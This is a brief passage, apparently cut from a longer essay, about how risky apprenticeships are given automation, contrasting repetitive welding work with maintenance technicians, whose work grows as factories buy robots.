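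The first view seems the better guide to the next ten years, but neither is reliable beyond that. An apprenticeship is still less risky than it may appear, because apprentices earn a wage while they train and lose less than a graduate with debts if the trade later declines. The risk also depends on the trade. A welder who makes the same seam all day competes with machines that have done this for decades, while a maintenance technician gets more work when a factory buys robots, at least until robots can repair each other.
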